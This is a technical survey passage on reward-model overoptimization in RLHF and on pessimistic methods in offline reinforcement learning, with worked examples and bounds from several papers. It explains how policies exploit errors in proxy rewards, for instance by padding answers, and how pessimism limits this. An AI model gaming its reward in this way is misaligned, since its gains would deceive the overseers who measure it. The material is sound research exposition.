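Other reward distributions give other curves. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the gain cannot exceed 0.9. An optimal policy reaches that gain at a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats, and moving further from the reference policy adds nothing. So the result shows that the square root is not a universal law, though it is still a good approximation for some rewards. The result also describes the reward that the policy is trained on, whereas the formulas for gold scores describe a reward that the policy is not trained on.

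Researchers can estimate the largest possible gain at each KL from the reference policy's own responses before training, which makes it a useful benchmark. On a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this limit at 2.76 for KL up to about 9 nats. Best-of-n reached 2.72, but no run of PPO or the related algorithm GRPO exceeded 2.12. This agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses KL inefficiently.

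They also bound the gold reward lost by optimizing a proxy. The loss is at most

$$\frac{W}{\lambda}\times(\text{standard deviation of the gold reward})\times(\text{root-mean-square error of the proxy})$$

where both quantities are taken over the reference policy's responses. If all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the factor $W$ can be as large as $e^{2B/\lambda}$. With $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ that is nearly 500 million, although the loss itself cannot exceed 2. The bound is therefore uninformative under strong optimization, when a developer most needs it.

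Their theorem on ensembles follows from this bound. Suppose a developer trains $n$ reward models independently, and that for every response the scores would average out to the gold reward over many training runs. The root-mean-square error of the ensemble's mean score and the bound on the loss then both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four models instead of one halves them.

The theorem assumes that the models share no bias. If every training run overrates long answers, so does the average, however many models it includes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The theorem also concerns the mean score, not a lower bound, so it supports averaging to reduce noise but does not support pessimism.

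### How much preference data helps

In the 2022 experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and more data helped after that, but no clean formula emerged. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they argue, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

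$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

In Aouad and colleagues' model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit any given prompt. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of the reference policy can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the rest. About $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the policy can at best pick the top one, whose expected reward is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons gets within a constant factor of the combined limit. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

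They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from another family, Qwen, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

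That is strong evidence that the benefit of data grows very slowly. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy the two were statistically indistinguishable in every setting. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root fit better. All the extra comparisons came from new prompts, so the experiment did not test the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts.

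The theory does not explain overoptimization, because its proofs use an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given the data. Any policy that uses only those data then has the same expected proxy and gold rewards, so further optimization may stop helping but does no harm on average. The expected gold reward can decline only if the proxy has worse errors. The theorem therefore shows when a larger KL budget stops improving the gold reward, but not when it starts to reduce it.

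The model also treats rewards as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. In the experiments, every gain came from new responses to new prompts, so the reward models were generalizing, and the theory represents this generalization only through the single number $p$. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

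### What a gold model leaves out

In the 2022 experiments, the gold model and its proxies shared an architecture and came from the same family of pretrained models. A response that scores too high on the proxy may also score too high on the gold model, and would then be counted as an improvement. The measured decline could therefore be too small or start too late. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings.

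The later experiments reduce this concern because GPT-4 judged Pythia models, and a Llama-based model supplied labels to Qwen proxies. The strongest evidence that the decline is real still comes from OpenAI's earlier summarization project, in which human labellers observed it directly.

Even a gold model less closely related to the proxy would leave out the difference between what labellers choose and what the designers want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. The experiment treats the gold model as correct, but its developers trained it on human choices, so it can repeat labellers' mistakes and add its own. In the riddle example, it scored the answer about potholes above "A sponge". If labellers favour long answers, a gold model trained on their choices will probably favour them too, and a policy that pads its answers will gain gold reward. A defence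 that raises gold scores in this design has made the policy less vulnerable to differences between the proxy and the gold model, but it may do nothing about errors that both models share.

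## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Suppose that past records cover two options, each paying between 0 and 1 per trial. Option A paid 0.70 on average over 10,000 trials, and option B paid 0.95 on average over 4. Someone must now choose one of them for good and cannot run more trials. B has the higher average, but four trials are weak evidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to stray from its true mean, gives a margin of error of

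$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

for $N$ trials. The true mean lies outside that margin with probability at most $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is 0.014 for A and 0.68 for B, so their *lower confidence bounds*, the averages minus the margins, are about 0.69 and 0.27. Ranking by average picks B, and ranking by lower bound picks A.

Pessimism, the lower-bound ranking, chooses A without assuming that B is worse. B's true mean may well be 0.9, in which case choosing A gives up 0.2 per trial. In return, the chooser can count on a mean of about 0.69, while B's could be as low as 0.27. If both options had the same number of trials, their margins would be equal and the two rankings would agree. Pessimism therefore changes a decision only where some estimates are less reliable than others.

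### Why one overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that covers any choice made by maximizing a proxy. Let $f$ be the true objective, $\hat f$ the proxy, $x^*$ the best option and $\hat x$ the option with the highest proxy score. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big) + \sup_x \big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \big)$$

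The infimum is small as long as the proxy does not badly underrate every good option. The supremum is the proxy's largest overestimate of any option. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses still yields the best one if the reward model scores it correctly and badly underrates the other 999. But if the model overrates one terrible response by enough, that response will be picked even when the other 999 are scored correctly.

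This is a worst-case bound, but Buckman and colleagues argue that realistic problems come close to it. Most policies are bad, and the data contain little information about most of them, so the most overrated policy is probably a bad one. This is a plausibility argument rather than a theorem, but it seems to fit text generation, where nearly all possible strings are worthless and nobody has judged them.

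Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate the loss into three parts. For a single choice among options with true means $\mu(a)$ and scores $\hat\mu(a)$, where $a^*$ is the best option and $\hat a$ the chosen one, the split is

$$\mu(a^*) - \mu(\hat a) = \underbrace{\hat\mu(\hat a) - \mu(\hat a)}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\mu(a^*) - \hat\mu(a^*)}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\hat\mu(a^*) - \hat\mu(\hat a)}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

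The optimization error is never positive if the algorithm picks the option with the highest score. Intrinsic uncertainty is the error in the estimated value of the best option. Which option is best does not depend on the data, so this error averages zero when the estimates are unbiased. Spurious correlation is the error in the estimated value of the chosen option. It does not average zero, because noise in the data affects which option is chosen.

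Suppose there are 100 options with a true mean of zero, each tried once with standard normal noise. The highest score will be about 2.5. If those are the only options, this overestimate does no harm, since they are all equally good and the optimization error cancels it. But if we add a thoroughly tested option with a true mean of 1, ranking by average score will almost always pick one of the options tried only once, whose true mean is 1 lower.

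### What the margin of error must satisfy

To remove the spurious correlation, Jin and colleagues subtract an *uncertainty quantifier*. In the single-choice case this is a function $\Gamma$ for which, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$|\hat\mu(a) - \mu(a)| \le \Gamma(a) \quad \text{for every option } a$$

The inequality has to hold for all options at once. Separate 95% intervals for 1,000 options could miss the true value for 50 of them on average, and maximization tends to select options whose estimates were too high. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, handle this by multiplying the $2$ inside the logarithm of Hoeffding's formula by the number of options. For A and B, the lower bounds become 0.69 and 0.21. The correction is small for well-tested options such as A, whose lower bound would be 0.67 even among a million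 options.

With such a $\Gamma$, the guarantee takes one line. Let $\hat a$ be the option with the highest $\hat\mu(a) - \Gamma(a)$. Then

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer inequalities follow from the definition of the quantifier, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most $2\Gamma(a^*)$, twice the margin of error on the best option, and this bound does not depend on the margins for the other options. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) say in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that they believe this inequality was already folklore.

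The same steps applied to the option with the highest average, $\hat a$, give a loss of at most $\Gamma(a^*) + \Gamma(\hat a)$. Since $\hat a$ could be any option, including the least tested, this bound is sure to be small only if the data cover every option well. Pessimism removes the second term because a penalized score never exceeds the true value. In exchange, the score of the best option may be too low by up to $2\Gamma(a^*)$.

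A useful quantifier must cover the error on every option and also be small on some good one. A constant equal to the whole range of the reward is valid because it meets the first requirement, but it penalizes all options equally, so the ranking stays the same and the guarantee is trivial. Both requirements need a proof or a test, even if the quantity is called "uncertainty".

### Decisions with several steps

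Jin and colleagues extend the method to problems in which each action affects the next state. Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, takes $K$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$ it does the following:

1. Estimate the value of every action in every state, as the immediate reward plus the pessimistic value already computed for the next state.
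2. Subtract the uncertainty quantifier $\Gamma_h$ for that state and action.
3. Clip the result to the possible range, between 0 and the number of steps left.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and record its value for use at the previous step.

An action that leads to a poorly documented state thus scores low even if the records document the action itself well, because the later penalty has already reduced the value of the state it leads to. Here $\Gamma_h$ must bound the error in the combined estimate of reward and next-state value. When it does, the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

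$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \Gamma_2(s_2,a_2) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, $s_h$ is the state it reaches at step $h$ and $a_h$ is the action it takes there. This is the single-choice result again, with the margin of error summed along the optimal policy's path. Nobody needs to know that path in advance. The behaviour in the records can also be mostly poor, as long as they contain enough of the good actions.

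The theorem leaves open how to construct $\Gamma_h$. Jin and colleagues give a construction for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$:

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\,\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{K} \phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top$$

If every state–action pair has its own feature, the penalty becomes $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. Shared features let data on one action reduce the penalty on another, even one that nobody has tried, but the reliability of this generalization depends on the quality of the features.

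If the data cover the optimal policy well, the loss shrinks in proportion to $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithms. With 100 features and 10 steps, and ignoring constants as well, the bound falls below the maximum possible return of 10 only after about 100 million episodes. A version of the algorithm that uses separate data for each step reduces $\beta$ by a factor of $\sqrt d$, but each estimate then uses fewer records.

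Jin and colleagues describe the guarantee as "assumption-free" because it does not require the data to cover any particular states or actions. The data must come from the same environment, but whoever collected it may have chosen actions in any way, even adversarially. If the data lacks the good actions, the theorem still holds, but the bound is too large to be useful.

### Covering one policy or all of them

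Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a single number. For a policy $\pi$, let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data with that state and action. The coefficient $C^\pi$ is the smallest number with

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

A coefficient of 1 means that the data exactly match the policy's own behaviour. In the opening example, the coefficient is about 1 for a policy that always chooses A and 2,501 for one that always chooses B. Earlier theory usually required a moderate coefficient for every policy. *Single-policy coverage* requires a moderate coefficient for only one good policy, and the guarantee then compares the result with that policy, whether or not it is optimal.

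The two requirements can differ greatly in practice. Suppose 1,000 options share 100,000 trials, with half of the trials on the best option and about 50 on each of the others. At a joint confidence of 95%, the margin of error is 0.01 for the best option and 0.33 for each of the others. Ranking by lower bound then loses at most 0.02 relative to the best option. The guaranteed limit on the loss from ranking by average is 0.34, and more trials of the best option would barely reduce it.

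That gap between the bounds reflects a real failure of ranking by average, which Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate with an option that always pays 0.5 and others that pay 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. If the records contain one trial each of 20 such inferior options, the chance that at least one of them paid 1 is 99.7%. Ranking by average then picks one that did, and its expected payoff is 0.25 lower than the best option's. They also prove that, for any dataset of 500 or more trials, there is a problem where the best option supplies over 90% of the data and ranking by average still loses nearly 0.3 in expectation. The lower-bound rule's loss in such problems shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

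When the data come mostly from an expert, simple imitation can do even better. If the best option accounts for more than half the trials, picking the most common option fails with a probability that falls exponentially in $N$. No single setting of the penalty lets the lower-bound rule match that rate and also keep its $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate when the best option is less common. This drawback disappears once there are at least two contexts, such as two different prompts. With $S$ contexts, the loss is then at most of order

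$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

where $C^*$ is the coefficient of the optimal policy, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors across the whole range of $C^*$.

The result treats every context separately, so it gives no useful guarantee when nearly every record has a different context, as is common with prompts. A guarantee for that case requires generalizing between contexts, for example through shared features. The penalty in the proof is also far too large to use. With two contexts, two options and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty for an option tried 10,000 times still equals the whole range of the reward. Anyone who implements the method will choose a smaller penalty by experiment, which the proof does not cover.

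### Penalizing each estimate or the whole policy

Separate lower bounds for each action or situation can be too cautious when combined, because their worst cases may contradict one another. Suppose a policy leads to situations X and Y with equal probability, and the data show only that one is worth 0.8 and the other 0.2. The lower bound for each situation is 0.2, so a method that penalizes them separately values the policy at 0.2, even though it is worth 0.5 whichever situation is better. The method would therefore rank a safe alternative worth 0.4 above the policy, and choosing that alternative would lose 0.1.

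Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by taking the minimum over whole value functions. For each policy $\pi$ they collect the functions $\mathcal{F}_{\pi,\varepsilon}$ that agree with the recorded rewards and transitions to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They then choose

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0, \pi)$$

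where $f(s_0,\pi)$ is the value of the policy from the starting state $s_0$. In a one-step problem, this evaluates each policy under the least favourable reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one does.

The method also allows a weaker notion of coverage that depends on the candidate functions. The policy may visit states unlike those in the data, provided that any candidate function with small errors on the data also has small errors in those states. If all the functions consistent with the data agree on an unfamiliar region, visiting it does not worsen the bound. In linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs fewer samples than Jin and colleagues' by a factor of order $d$, the number of features.

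Finding the exact maximum and minimum is impractical for large classes of functions, and the practical version that Xie and colleagues designed has somewhat weaker guarantees. The theorem also requires that some candidate function closely approximate the true values, and setting $\varepsilon$ correctly requires knowing how closely. Pessimism doesn't correct a mistake that every candidate function shares, because the most pessimistic candidate makes it too.

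### The algorithms that came before the proofs

Several practical algorithms preceded this theory. *MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimization, learns to simulate the environment from the records and trains the policy on simulated experience. The simulator is an ensemble of neural networks that each predict a distribution over the next state. To discourage the policy from exploiting the simulator's mistakes, MOPO replaces the reward by

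$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Subtracting $\lambda u$ resembles subtracting $\Gamma$, but $\lambda u$ is not guaranteed to exceed the actual error. The predicted spread partly reflects randomness in the environment, and networks trained on the same records can all predict a small spread around a wrong value. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) states that well-calibrated uncertainty and a suitable $\lambda$ should in theory yield only safe improvements on the recorded behaviour. In practice, MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

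*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related algorithm, MOReL, which ends a simulated episode when the ensemble's disagreement is high. MOReL's theory assumes access to a valid measure of uncertainty, which Xie and colleagues call highly nontrivial to obtain for general function classes.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies pessimism directly to the Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a state. It uses no simulator or separate measure of uncertainty. During training, the algorithm lowers high estimates and raises the estimates for actions in the data. An action with a high estimate but no records therefore loses its advantage. Xie and colleagues accept the theoretical argument for problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, but they regard the extension to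 neural networks as heuristic.

Other methods penalize a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. Buckman and colleagues call them *proximal* and show that they are a special case of subtracting uncertainty, with a crude measure that treats every departure as equally unknown. This measure makes them easy to implement, but even with unlimited records they may never find the optimal policy, because the penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour remains. Subtracting an estimate of uncertainty that shrinks as records accumulate avoids this problem.

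The best degree of pessimism generally lies between none and full. Buckman and colleagues scale the uncertainty penalty by a number $\alpha$ between 0 (no pessimism) and 1 (full pessimism). In their bound, the margin of error on a good policy has weight $1+\alpha$ and the largest margin on any policy has weight $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ therefore removes the largest margin but doubles the weight on the good policy's margin. They tested their predictions in a small grid world and on four simplified Atari games.

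### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Jin and colleagues concluded that pessimism is not only provably efficient but also minimax optimal for linear problems, apart from factors of the dimension and the number of steps. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a substantially smaller loss in its worst case. Xiao and colleagues challenged the significance of that claim. They consider $k$ options, with $n_i$ trials of option $i$, and rules that choose the highest value of

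$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, zero gives ranking by average, and a positive $\alpha$ gives optimism, which prefers options that might turn out to be very good. All of these rules are provably minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as $\alpha$ is not too large in either direction.

In the opening example, ranking by average loses 0.30 if B's true mean is 0.40, and pessimism loses 0.25 if it is 0.95. Every rule misjudges the least-tested option in some problem, and the number of times that option was tried determines the worst-case loss for every rule.

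No rule comes close to the best possible performance on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which it does arbitrarily worse than some other minimax-optimal algorithm. Pessimism does well when the data contain many trials of at least one good option, while optimism does well when they contain many trials of all the bad ones, leaving only good options uncertain. For instance, if people had tried only the bad options, a pessimistic algorithm would keep choosing among them, while an optimistic one would choose an untried option and do better.

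However, datasets that favour optimism are much less common. Xiao and colleagues choose at random which $m$ of the $k$ options have plentiful data, then compare upper bounds on the loss. With 10 options, 5 of them well tested, pessimism has the smaller bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With only two options, that minimum drops to 50%. In simulations of actual losses, pessimism also wins on a larger share of problems as the number of options increases. Real datasets probably favour pessimism even more, because people rarely collect data by deliberately trying only bad options.

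Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion that does separate the rules. They divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when that option is already known. For pessimism, this ratio stays within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ of a constant, where $n$ is the total number of trials. The ratios for optimism and for ranking by average can grow without limit, even after allowing for that factor.

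The criterion allows a large loss when there is little data on the best option, which is where pessimism does badly. The earlier optimality results make the same allowance. Jin and colleagues divide the loss by the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path, and Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the data cover the optimal policy to a stated degree. The proofs therefore do not conflict. They support pessimism for datasets that contain good behaviour, but give no reason to expect it to find good behaviour that is missing from the data.

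A different argument for pessimism is based on safety. Regret, the loss in all of these results, counts a missed opportunity the same as an equally large mistake. If some mistakes are irreversible, a designer may accept many missed opportunities to avoid them. Cohen and Hutter develop this idea in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealized agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world, chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across them, and can hand control to a human mentor. Under an assumption about the models, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even if its designers did not think to forbid it. Over time the agent does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

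## Pessimism with human comparisons and the conditions it needs

Zhu and colleagues adapted the proofs for pessimism from numerical rewards to human comparisons and proved that pessimism still limits the loss. They also constructed a problem in which a policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward incurs a loss no matter how many comparisons the reward is fitted to. Their proof and a later generalization together yield six conditions that a practical defence must meet for the guarantee to apply.

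### An ellipsoid around the fitted reward

The analysis assumes that the true reward is linear,

$$r^*(x,y) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ lists $d$ known features of a prompt and response, and $\theta^*$ holds their unknown weights. Real reward models look a little like this. They often end in a small linear layer on top of the network's final hidden state, as Lambert notes, so $\phi$ could be that hidden state. But the assumption also requires the rest of the network to stay fixed. InstructGPT's developers could train the lower layers as well, and Zhu and colleagues say that they hold them fixed only to simplify the theory.

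Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the chance that one response beats another depends only on the weights and the difference in features. Write $z_i$ for that difference in comparison $i$. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate $\hat\theta$, and its accuracy depends on the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

which is the covariance of the feature differences. If no two compared responses ever differed in politeness, the entries of $\Sigma$ for politeness are zero, and the labels contain no information about its weight. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error satisfies

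$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; \rho, \qquad \rho = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

Here $B$ is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, $C$ is a universal constant, $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, and $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. The weight vectors that satisfy this inequality when substituted for $\theta^*$ form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, which is narrower in directions where the compared responses differed more.

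*Pessimistic maximum likelihood* values each policy under the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid. Let $u_\pi$ be the average features of the policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector $v$, which can be zero for now. Then

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top u_\pi - \rho\, w(u_\pi), \qquad w(u) = \sqrt{u^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u}$$

To derive this, write a candidate as $\hat\theta + e$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most that an error $e$ inside the ellipsoid can subtract from the policy's value is $\rho\,w(u_\pi)$. (The limit on the weights' length excludes some of the ellipsoid, which can only raise the minimum, so the formula is still a lower bound.)

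The first term is the ordinary reward-model score, and the second resembles the penalty that Jin and colleagues used for linear problems. However, this penalty is computed after averaging the policy's features over prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the policy's answers have features $u$ and $-u$. Any error in the weights that overrates one answer underrates the other by the same amount. The policy's average score is therefore exact and its penalty is zero, whereas separate penalties for the two answers would not cancel.

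### Upper and lower bounds on the loss

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest $\hat J$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\rho\, w(u_{\pi^*})$$

where $J$ is the true value and $\pi^*$ the best policy. As in the single-choice proof, the bound contains the margin of error on the best policy and no others. The inequality also holds if any other policy replaces $\pi^*$ on both sides.

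The factor $w(u_{\pi^*})$ measures coverage. It is small if labellers often compared responses that differ in the same way as the best policy's responses differ from the reference vector. As long as this factor stays bounded, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

No method can do much better on every problem with the same coverage. For more than six features, a coverage level $\Lambda\ge 2$ and enough data, Zhu and colleagues construct a set of problems such that every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on at least one of them. The upper and lower bounds therefore depend in the same way on the number of features, the amount of data and the coverage. They may not depend in the same way on the range of the rewards, because the lower bound uses only problems with small weights.

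The guarantee extends to rankings. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and fitted the pairs as separate comparisons. This still gives a bound of the same form, but fitting the whole ranking is more efficient with enough data. In simulations with rankings of four and nine items, the whole-ranking fit had a smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine.

### Why maximizing the fitted reward can fail forever

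The failure example has one prompt and four responses. Labellers compare A with B in $n - 1$ of the $n$ comparisons and B with C in the other. They never see D, which is the best response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Typical fitted reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

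The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, goes wrong in the following steps:

1. B is worse than C by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model it still wins their only comparison 27% of the time.
2. That comparison is the only evidence about the weight on the first feature, because A and B have the same value for it.
3. If B wins, a larger first weight always makes the data more probable. The fit raises it until the limit on the weights' length stops it, at about 1.4. The true weight is −1.
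4. A and B both have the first feature, so the fit overrates both by about 2.4.
5. The greedy policy picks A or B, and loses 1.0 or 1.1 compared with D.

Additional comparisons of A with B improve the estimate of the second weight but do not change the estimate of the first. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$, although their written argument covers only $n>500$. This bound is conservative, because the expected loss approaches 0.27 with many comparisons. B wins 27% of the time, and when it does, the greedy policy usually loses 1.0.

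Meanwhile, the reward model appears to improve. The mistake about B and C has a weight of only $1/n$ in the average squared error on the compared pairs, so the average falls towards zero as $n$ grows. A held-out set drawn from the same distribution would consist almost entirely of comparisons between A and B, so the model could score well on it even though the error that determines which response the policy picks goes undetected.

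The pessimistic policy avoids A and B. The penalty on B never shrinks, because the width $w$ is $\sqrt n$ along the first feature (taking $\lambda$ as negligible), which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in $\rho$. Whenever the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the lower bounds for A and B cannot exceed their true rewards of −0.9 and −1. C has a lower bound of 0 because all its features are zero. The penalty on D shrinks because D differs from C as A differs from B. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses C at first, which loses 0.1, and switches to D once D's lower bound rises above zero.

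The calculation selects D even though D never appears in the data. Comparisons between two bad responses can identify the best one here only because the features are right and the reward is exactly linear in them. If A were better than B for a reason that did not apply to D, the calculation would still select D with the same confidence.

In a simulation of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank as comparisons were added, while the greedy policy's did not. This confirms the algebra for the problem it was written for. Zhu and colleagues connect the greedy policy's failure to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The same mechanism is plausible there, but those experiments did not isolate it.

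Better data would also have solved the problem. The ellipsoid shows which pair to label next, which is the one whose feature difference has the largest width. Here that means comparing A with C or B with D. Repeating those comparisons would correct the first weight and make the greedy policy safe.

### Uncertainty about differences, not scores

Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, uncertainty about a single score can be unlimited even when the labels settle which response is better. The reference vector $v$ deals with this. In a second example from Zhu and colleagues, a prompt has two responses with features

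$$\phi(y_0) = (1,1), \qquad \phi(y_1) = (1,0)$$

The first feature is the same for both, so its weight acts as a constant added to every score for that prompt. All the comparisons have a feature difference of $(0,1)$ or its negative, and so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With $v=0$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the widths are 10.05 for $y_0$ and 10 for $y_1$. Both grow without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so the guarantee becomes vacuous. Almost all of this uncertainty is about the shared constant, which doesn't affect which response is better. Setting $v=\phi(y_1)$ cancels the constant, so the width measures only the uncertainty about the difference between the two responses. It is then below 1 for $y_0$ and zero for $y_1$.

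Subtracting $v$ never changes the ranking under a fixed set of weights, but it can change the pessimistic ranking because it changes the penalties. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data, but this gives a bad result in their own four-response example.

The most common response there is B, which appears in every comparison. Measured relative to B, the lower bound for B is zero, and the bound for A rises towards 0.1 as comparisons accumulate. C and D both differ from B in the first feature, and the only label about that feature cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that B is better than both. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses A or B and loses at least 1.0 every time, which is worse than the greedy policy's average loss of 0.27. The theorem still holds, but the width for D is now about $\sqrt n$ and the bound does not shrink.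 The earlier analysis succeeded because $v=0$ matches the features of C.

Good coverage means the comparisons connect a good policy to the baseline. Plenty of data on the baseline alone is not enough, and if the baseline is poor, pessimism can keep the policy on bad answers that are well represented in the data.

### The cost of a wide reward range

The bound contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$$

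where $R$ is the largest possible difference between two rewards. It is about 5 for $R=1$ and about 150 for $R=5$. Because $\gamma^2$ multiplies $n$, the wider range requires roughly 875 times as many comparisons for the same bound. (The lemma prints $R=LB$, where $L$ limits the length of the feature vectors, but its proof uses $2LB$, since rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by that much. On the proof's version, raising $LB$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the data requirement by more than 5 million.)

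This is because lopsided comparisons carry little information about the size of the reward gap. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the better response's chance of winning. Raising it from 5 to 6 adds only about 0.4 points, so it takes a great many labels to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6. The theorem assumes every comparison has the widest possible gap, so learning from closely matched responses should work better than the bound implies.

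### General reward models

Neural reward models are not linear in fixed features. Zhu and colleagues also analyse smooth nonlinear rewards, but their error bound for this case includes a term that depends on the reward function's curvature and does not vanish as $n$ grows. They leave open how to remove it.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the difficulty by defining the confidence set through the labels instead of the parameters. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, starts with a class $\mathcal G$ of reward functions, which could be neural networks, and does the following:

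1. Find the function in $\mathcal G$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. Keep every function whose log-likelihood is within a tolerance $\zeta$ of that maximum. Call this set $\mathcal R$.
3. Choose the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(J(\pi;r) - J(\mu;r)\big)$$

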